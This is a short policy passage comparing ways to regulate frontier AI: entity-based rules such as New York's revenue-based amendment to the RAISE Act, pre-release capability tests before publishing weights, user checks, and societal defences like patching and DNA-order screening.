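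Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that governments regulate the largest AI companies instead of individual models. New York has moved in this direction. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that lawmakers switched from defining large developers by compute to defining them by revenue. Revenue is easy to check, and a revenue test spares small companies and universities. But a well-funded company with few sales avoids the heavier duties, however capable its models are.

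Other proposals focus on the decision to release a model, on its users and on society's defences. Release is the last point at which a developer can prevent copying. Requiring dangerous-capability tests before anyone publishes a model's weights would cover cheap models as well as expensive ones, and would leave most research alone. But such a rule binds only developers within the government's reach, and a model released in any country becomes available worldwide. Checks on users fail for the same reason once the model runs on private machines.

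Defences such as software fixes and screening DNA orders work regardless of who trained the model or where it runs, though many organisations are slow to install fixes and screening delays legitimate customers. If an autonomous system could cause a catastrophe by itself, these defences might not be enough, and this possibility is MIRI's main reason for wanting to stop anyone from training such systems.
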